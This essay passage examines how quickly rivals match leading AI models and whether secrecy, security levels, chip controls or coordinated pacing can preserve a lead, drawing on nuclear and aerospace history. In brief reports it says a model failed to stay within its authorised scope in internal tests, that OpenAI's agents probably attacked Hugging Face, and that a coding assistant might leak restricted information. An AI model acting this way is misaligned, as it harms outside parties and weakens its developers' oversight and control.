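In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.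 MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding appealed and that the State Department sanctioned his business network.

At sentencing the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", but in August he had found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The earlier finding seems closer to the results, because eighteen months after his first upload Ding was still only proposing to build a copy of Google's system. Fuchs, by contrast, gave his documents to a state that already had a laboratory of physicists to read them.

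Ding took information on how to build and run a data centre. The charges did not concern a secret training technique or model weights, so his case is weak evidence that theft explains the short lags between models. Court cases may miss such thefts, though, because the most successful thieves are the least likely to be caught and tried.

### Why some techniques spread slowly

Not every AI technique reaches rivals in months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties of an algorithmic insight that help explain why the lag varies. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily the insight leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would gain from it.

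| Property | A rival is likely to match it soon if | A rival may need much longer if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | One person can explain it in a few sentences | It takes tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Many employees need it for their work | A small team keeps it to itself |
| Medium | It appears in shared code, documents and slides | It exists mostly in a few experts' heads |
| Observability | Users can infer it from the product | It leaves no visible trace |
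| Transferability | It works on other models and chips | It works only on the developer's own system |
| Shelf life | Others are about to discover it | Nobody else is working on anything similar |

The technique behind o1 was easy to match on most of these counts. Its central idea is short, and anyone who used o1 could see that the model reasoned at length before answering. The technique also works on other companies' models, and DeepSeek was already doing related research. A complete system for preparing data and training a model is much harder to match, because it is large and outsiders see only the finished model. Single-crystal turbine blades are an extreme case, because outsiders can learn very little from a finished blade about how to cast it.

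Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. A developer may therefore keep a minor improvement secret for years even if competitors learn its best idea within a month.

### Skill in large training runs

Large training runs are the strongest reason to think that AI still depends on tacit knowledge. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and some will fail. If each chip failed once in five years (an invented figure), a run would have a failure about every 44 hours on 1,000 chips, every 4.4 hours on 10,000 chips, and every 26 minutes on 100,000 chips. Engineers also have to notice when the training itself is going wrong and decide whether to wait, change a setting or go back to an earlier version. A technique that worked in a small trial may fail in a large run, where each mistake costs far more.

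The delay in matching GPT-4 is the one most likely to have come from a lack of skill. Meta had money and experienced researchers, but took more than a year to match GPT-4 with an open-weight model. Meta may also have needed time to get enough chips, so lack of skill was probably not the only cause. DeepSeek matched o1 much faster, partly because it could add the new technique to a large model it already knew how to train.

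If a lack of skill caused the early delays, they should shrink as rivals gain practice. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides recent AI history into eras, each beginning when one company jumps ahead, and finds that open-weight developers have caught up with the first model of each new era in half the time they took in the previous one. Practice would explain this, but so would distillation or staff moving between developers.

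A better test would be a company with plenty of chips and all the published methods but no experienced engineers. Such a company is hard to find, because one that can afford the chips can usually afford to hire engineers from a rival. Tacit knowledge may matter as much in AI as it did in jet engines but cause much shorter delays, because companies can hire the people who have it.

### Four cases compared

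The table sets the two AI models beside three of the weapons cases and judges how much each cause contributed to the delay.

| | Soviet bomb | Chinese version of the Spey engine | J-20 | o1 to R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events compared | First American and first Soviet test | Sale of the rights and first home-made engines | F-22 and J-20 entering service | Releases of o1-preview and R1 |
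| Lag | 4 years | 37 years | 12 years | 130 days |
| Late start | Large, since the project stayed small until 1945 | None, since the count starts with the sale | Large, since each aircraft took about 20 years | None, since DeepSeek had already begun related work |
| Learning how it was done | Small, thanks to spies | Small for the design, which Rolls-Royce supplied | Uncertain, since the stolen files came late | Small |
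| Materials and plant | Large, because of uranium | Moderate, since the sale included machinery | Moderate | Small, since DeepSeek had chips |
| Skill and manufacturing | Moderate | Large | Large, especially for the engine | Probably small |
| Making the parts work together | Moderate | Moderate | Large | Small |

Design secrecy was not the main cause of delay in any of the three weapons cases. The Soviets had a description of the bomb, and China had the rights to the Spey engine. Better secrecy about the F-22 could not have delayed the start of China's own stealth fighter.

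R1 is the only case in which the rival had almost everything it needed before the leader's success became public, which makes it an unusually favourable example for AI. A rival without chips or trained staff would also have had large entries in the last column.

The table also compares whole weapons with a single technique, which exaggerates the difference between the fields. A fairer nuclear comparison for R1 would be one idea, such as placing uranium in spaced lumps throughout a reactor. Soviet physicists had that idea in 1943 but waited more than three years for enough uranium to use it.

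### What four months is worth

A lag of four months can still be a large lead if the field moves fast enough. The lead in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the pace of progress:

lead = lag × pace

The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a four-month lag corresponds to about five points. Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models, about the same as the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The generous rule behind the four-month figure may explain why the measured gap is larger.

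A difference of eight points matters in practice. It is roughly the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI found that the two models' odds of solving a task differed twelvefold.

AI lags also look longer when measured in generations of the technology. The leader on Epoch AI's index has typically changed every seven weeks, so a four-month lag spans two or three changes of leader. The J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22, and in that time the United States introduced only one new stealth fighter, the F-35. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb before the United States had tested a fusion bomb.

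Whether the lag in months or the gap in points matters more depends on the use. If a model can break into a company's network, the lag is the time the company has to fix its defences before a rival's model can do the same. The leader's newer model does not lengthen that time. 80,000 Hours expects China to take about six months to match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised national security concerns in 2026. The Soviet bomb likewise mattered because it ended the American monopoly, even though the United States had many more bombs.

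When two companies or armies compete with their best models, the difference in ability matters more than the time lag. That difference would grow if progress sped up, even if the lag stayed the same. If progress rose from 15 to 30 points a year, a rival four months behind would trail by ten points instead of five.

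## Whether secrecy can buy time in AI

The value of a lead depends on what the leader does with it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. During those years it built a stockpile and sought international control of atomic energy, but it did not achieve that control.

### What the United States did with its monopoly

The stockpile grew slowly for two years and then very fast. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives these year-end totals.

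| Year | Weapons in the stockpile |
| --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1951 | 438 |

The United States added far more weapons to its arsenal in the last year of its nuclear lead than in the first. In early 1947 it probably had parts for only seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. It built 123 weapons in 1949, more than twice as many as in all the earlier years together. If the Soviet Union had tested its bomb a year earlier, in August 1948, the United States would have had fewer than 50. If the Soviets had needed two more years, the time Richard Rhodes thinks spying saved them, it would have had at least 299. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, including 235 for 1949, but they show the same late surge.

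More time would probably not have helped the negotiations as much. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. According to Ord, Bohr won over President Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord thinks the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already supplying the information, though he doubts anyone can know whether it would have prevented the Cold War.

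In 1946 the American government's Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international organisation that would control the world's uranium and do all dangerous nuclear work itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the scheme relied on openness instead of immediate punishment, so it needed Soviet cooperation. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June, telling delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His version added punishments for violators that no country could veto.

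The Baruch Plan asked the Soviets to accept intrusive inspections in return for an American promise to give up its bombs later. According to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, negotiations lasted until the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), as summarized by Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. Hatz also cites Boudreaux, who concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States could make the offer because only it had the bomb, but this monopoly also made the offer look unfair.

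### The case for guarding algorithmic secrets

The best-known argument for stronger secrecy in AI comes from Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner complained that thousands of employees had access to the most important secrets, that researchers gossiped at parties, and that passers-by could look through office windows. He expected American companies to leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

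Aschenbrenner thought that well-kept secrets could be worth as much to American companies as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as it has recently, the equivalent in time is

log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85 years, and log 100 / log 15 ≈ 1.7 years

or about 10 to 20 months. That is close to the lead of one to two years that he hoped for. He argued that such a lead would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck race with "no room at all to get safety right".

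Even perfect secrecy would take years to produce a tenfold advantage, because rivals would keep the methods they already know. Algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a rival that made no progress would take about 2.1 years to fall tenfold behind. If the rival's own improvements made its compute go 1.7 times as far each year, half the leader's progress on a logarithmic scale, it would take 4.2 years.

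Later events weakened part of Aschenbrenner's argument. He expected reinforcement learning to be one of the breakthroughs worth hiding. OpenAI used it for o1-preview and hid the method, but DeepSeek, which had already begun related work, released R1 only 130 days after o1-preview came out. Secrecy could delay rivals longer when nobody else is close to finding the technique.

Aschenbrenner also argued that the secrets can be protected. At any one company, he thought, only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. Some trading firms manage to keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But these firms mainly guard against competitors. Aschenbrenner accepted that, without help from their own government, companies could not keep out a foreign government that made theft its top priority.

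He replied to the objection that security slows research by saying that American companies would be better off progressing at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping the results than progressing at full speed and losing everything. Whether he is right depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from its own research and how much from copying, and Chinese companies do some of both. If the rival does its own research, a 10 per cent slowdown shortens the leader's lead by 1.2 months each year, so better security has to delay the rival by more than that to be worthwhile. If the rival only copies, it slows down along with the leader, and the slowdown doesn't shorten the lead.

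### Safety research cannot wait for the lead

Ord used the example of the atomic spies to argue that research on AI safety has to happen alongside research on capability. Some people had suggested that developers should first make AI more powerful, then work out how to control it just before it reached general intelligence. Ord replied that the key ideas would leak too soon to leave time for the second step.

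Ord considered the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, because it had invested heavily in spy networks and many Western intellectuals sympathised with communism. He partly accepted this, but thought that a belief in open technology might similarly lead people to leak secrets. AI researchers also often change employers, which makes leaks more likely still.

Ord's advice is sound whether or not his estimate of the leaks is right, because early safety research is useful however long the lead is. But it can't replace a lead entirely, since some problems appear only in a finished model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Nobody could have run those tests before the model existed. A developer that finds such a problem needs time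 to fix it, and it loses more by taking that time when a rival is close behind.

### RAND's five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what it would take to protect algorithmic insights. At a workshop in May 2025, 20 experts rated how feasible each method of attack would be for five classes of attacker, and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or stronger than necessary, and defined five levels of security, each meant to stop one class of attacker.

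| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sensitive research stays within the teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, no personal devices |
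| 4 | Leading spy agency in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Encryption between compartments, soundproofed rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | Leading spy agency with the theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No remote work, living quarters on site |

The researchers listed 44 methods of attack. They took 38 from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights and added six because insights, unlike weights, can pass between people in conversation. The additions include coaxing secrets out of employees, learning them from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources. They also thought that even amateurs could succeed with several methods, such as using exposed passwords.

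A company cannot lock up what its researchers know, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization. At level 2, this is an informal habit of sharing research only with those who need it. By level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company should learn the secrets of only one. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

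That last rule would especially hinder AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Los Alamos made an exception to strict compartments for the same reason, though its physical security was much like that of level 5. Its leaks therefore show that strict physical security is not enough, but they don't show how well strict compartments would have worked.

AI also creates a new way around compartments. The workshop's organisers warn that an internal coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might reveal restricted information to unauthorised employees. As a company hands more research to AI, its AI systems need access to more information.

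Levels 1 and 2 cost little, and many companies may already meet them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Google said Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second level of the earlier RAND scheme for weights. Staff would notice the restrictions at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole company worked. They would require special buildings and vetted staff, which could take years to arrange, probably with government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations.

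They do not estimate how much any security level would slow research or how many more months it would keep a rival behind. The workshop could hardly have supplied those figures, because only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research, while most knew about security. The experts largely agreed that the top levels would be costly and that a determined state would be hard to stop without them, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost.

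### Other costs of secrecy

Strict security could also make hiring harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China by some measures, which would make it difficult to complete background checks on many of them. The policy researcher Dean Ball said that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

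Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies, told AI Frontiers that the highest level of security would affect only small groups, because most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the weights of the best model. In the RAND study of insights, he and his co-authors expect a sharper conflict between security and productivity than for weights, because researchers use insights every day.

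Secrecy can also make decisions worse by keeping well-informed people out of them. In 1941 Roosevelt assigned nuclear policy to a small committee of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about the bomb's consequences came from scientists. He suggests that the government could have asked for their written advice without promising to follow it.

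Congress had the same difficulty after the war. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". Only a few officials knew that the answer was somewhere between 50 and 170. The energy secretary did not release the early figures to the public until 1993, according to the federation's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

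AI companies can hide their best models in a similar way. AI Frontiers describes how companies use models internally for months before releasing them, so policymakers and outside auditors may not see dangerous capabilities when they first appear. Companies that use these models to speed up their own research have another reason not to share them. But a company can keep its methods secret without hiding what its models can do. AI Frontiers proposes requiring companies to tell the government about their most capable internal models and their security plans.

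The months before release can also be useful to people outside the company. Security firms could use an unreleased model to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had a model as good. A lead of a few months might be enough.

American law limits how far the government could impose secrecy. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They think courts would presume a ban on publishing such research unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The judge in the *Progressive* case accepted a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb, but the bomb's power was already known, and the dangers of a new training method would be much harder to prove. Mark and Scher think the right to free speech probably protects algorithms but not model weights,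 so the government could restrict weights more easily.

### Chips as fissile material

Governments can also try to keep a lead by controlling materials, as the United States did when it bought up the world's uranium. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. Hatz describes several proposals to control AI through chips. One is Chips for Peace, named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Its member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

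In one respect, chips are easier to control than uranium was. Soviet prospectors could find new uranium deposits, but a country cut off from ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, cannot find another supplier.

The comparison between chips and enriched uranium fails in other respects. A developer can rent chips abroad or make do with fewer. Chip sales are also harder to read as a warning sign, because businesses everywhere buy chips for ordinary work, whereas enriched uranium has so few uses that any sale to a new customer is suspicious.

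Better algorithms also make existing chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today should take about 1,250 in two years and 156 in four, provided training takes equally long. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind the frontier for as long as the leader keeps advancing, but they only delay when the rival reaches any particular level. To keep one dangerous capability from spreading, a country would have to keep tightening the limit on chips.

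Each leaked algorithmic insight lowers the number of chips a rival needs, so poor secrecy weakens export controls on chips. Aschenbrenner complained that American companies were leaking insights worth as much as the government's restrictions on chip exports, which he thought tripled the cost of compute for Chinese companies.

### If AI does the research

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI made research faster. Suppose a model triples the speed of its developer's research, and a rival gets an equally good model four months later. In those four months the leader completes research that would have taken a year at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, but it starts a year behind by that measure.

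A thief would also have more to gain. A model stolen today will soon be out of date, but AI Frontiers points out that a stolen model able to do AI research would also help the thief build the next one. Aschenbrenner's worst case was the theft of such a model just as progress was speeding up, which could wipe out the American lead at once.

AI companies reported rapid progress in 2026 towards automating AI research and development. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern that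 could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. People had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

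Faster coding has also not yet clearly increased the overall pace of progress. By Epoch AI's measure, the frontier has advanced at a fairly steady rate since September 2024. Companies may have needed AI's help just to maintain that rate as improvements became harder to find, or the effect may come later, since most of the rise in Anthropic's figure happened within six months. AI is doing more of the work, but the evidence does not yet show that a month's lead is worth more than it was in 2024.

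If research does speed up, a lead may still not improve safety. Four months would allow a year's worth of research only on problems where AI sped up the work equally. People would still have to examine the results, decide whether to trust them and agree on what to do, all within the same four months.

### Pausing and pacing

Some companies already let their safety decisions depend on how far ahead they are. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

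A company that pauses alone lets others pass it and may not make the world any safer, so it has reason to pause only if it has a large lead. But hardly any company could have one while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are almost level. Even if one company secretly had a large lead, it might not know, because its competitors hide their best models too.

A company may pause without a lead if it has a specific reason. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after discovering that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

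In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a much longer slowdown, one that would give the world an extra year or two. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate across the world. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others. Such evaluators could reduce one drawback of secrecy, because they could examine a hidden model without publishing the methods behind it.

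A simple calculation shows why he needs the other steps. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, while its rival continues at the leader's old speed. The rival catches up after

L / (1 − s) months

and by then the leader has gained

(1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L months

of extra time. American companies are about six and a half months ahead of Chinese ones. If they all went at half speed, Chinese companies would catch up in 13 months, and the Americans would have gained six and a half months compared with going at full speed. Slowing down more gently would postpone the moment when the Chinese caught up, but it would not increase the total. A leader that slows down alone can gain only as much extra time as its lead.

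The limit is less strict if the rival depends on the leader. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese companies would trail by over a year without American ones to follow, preventing distillation, theft and other copying might eventually gain American companies the lower end of Amodei's range. This is a better argument for security than hoping to hide one great breakthrough, though it assumes that the defences would work and that Chinese companies would not find other ways to catch up. To gain two years, American companies would still need China to slow down as well.

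Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject any plan that depends on staying ahead. They think an American project racing to dominate AI would carry too great a risk of war and of people losing control of it. They want countries to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, partly by monitoring chips. Secrecy would still matter under such a halt, because better algorithms would let people do dangerous work with fewer chips, and inspectors would find that work harder to detect.

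Reactions to Amodei's essay were mixed. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to give evaluators access too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", though his government agreed to hold talks with China about AI.

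A large lead may make such talks harder. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The superpowers agreed to the treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop more countries from getting them. If AI follows the same pattern, stronger secrecy would give the United States more time to slow down alone but might make China less willing to slow down with it.
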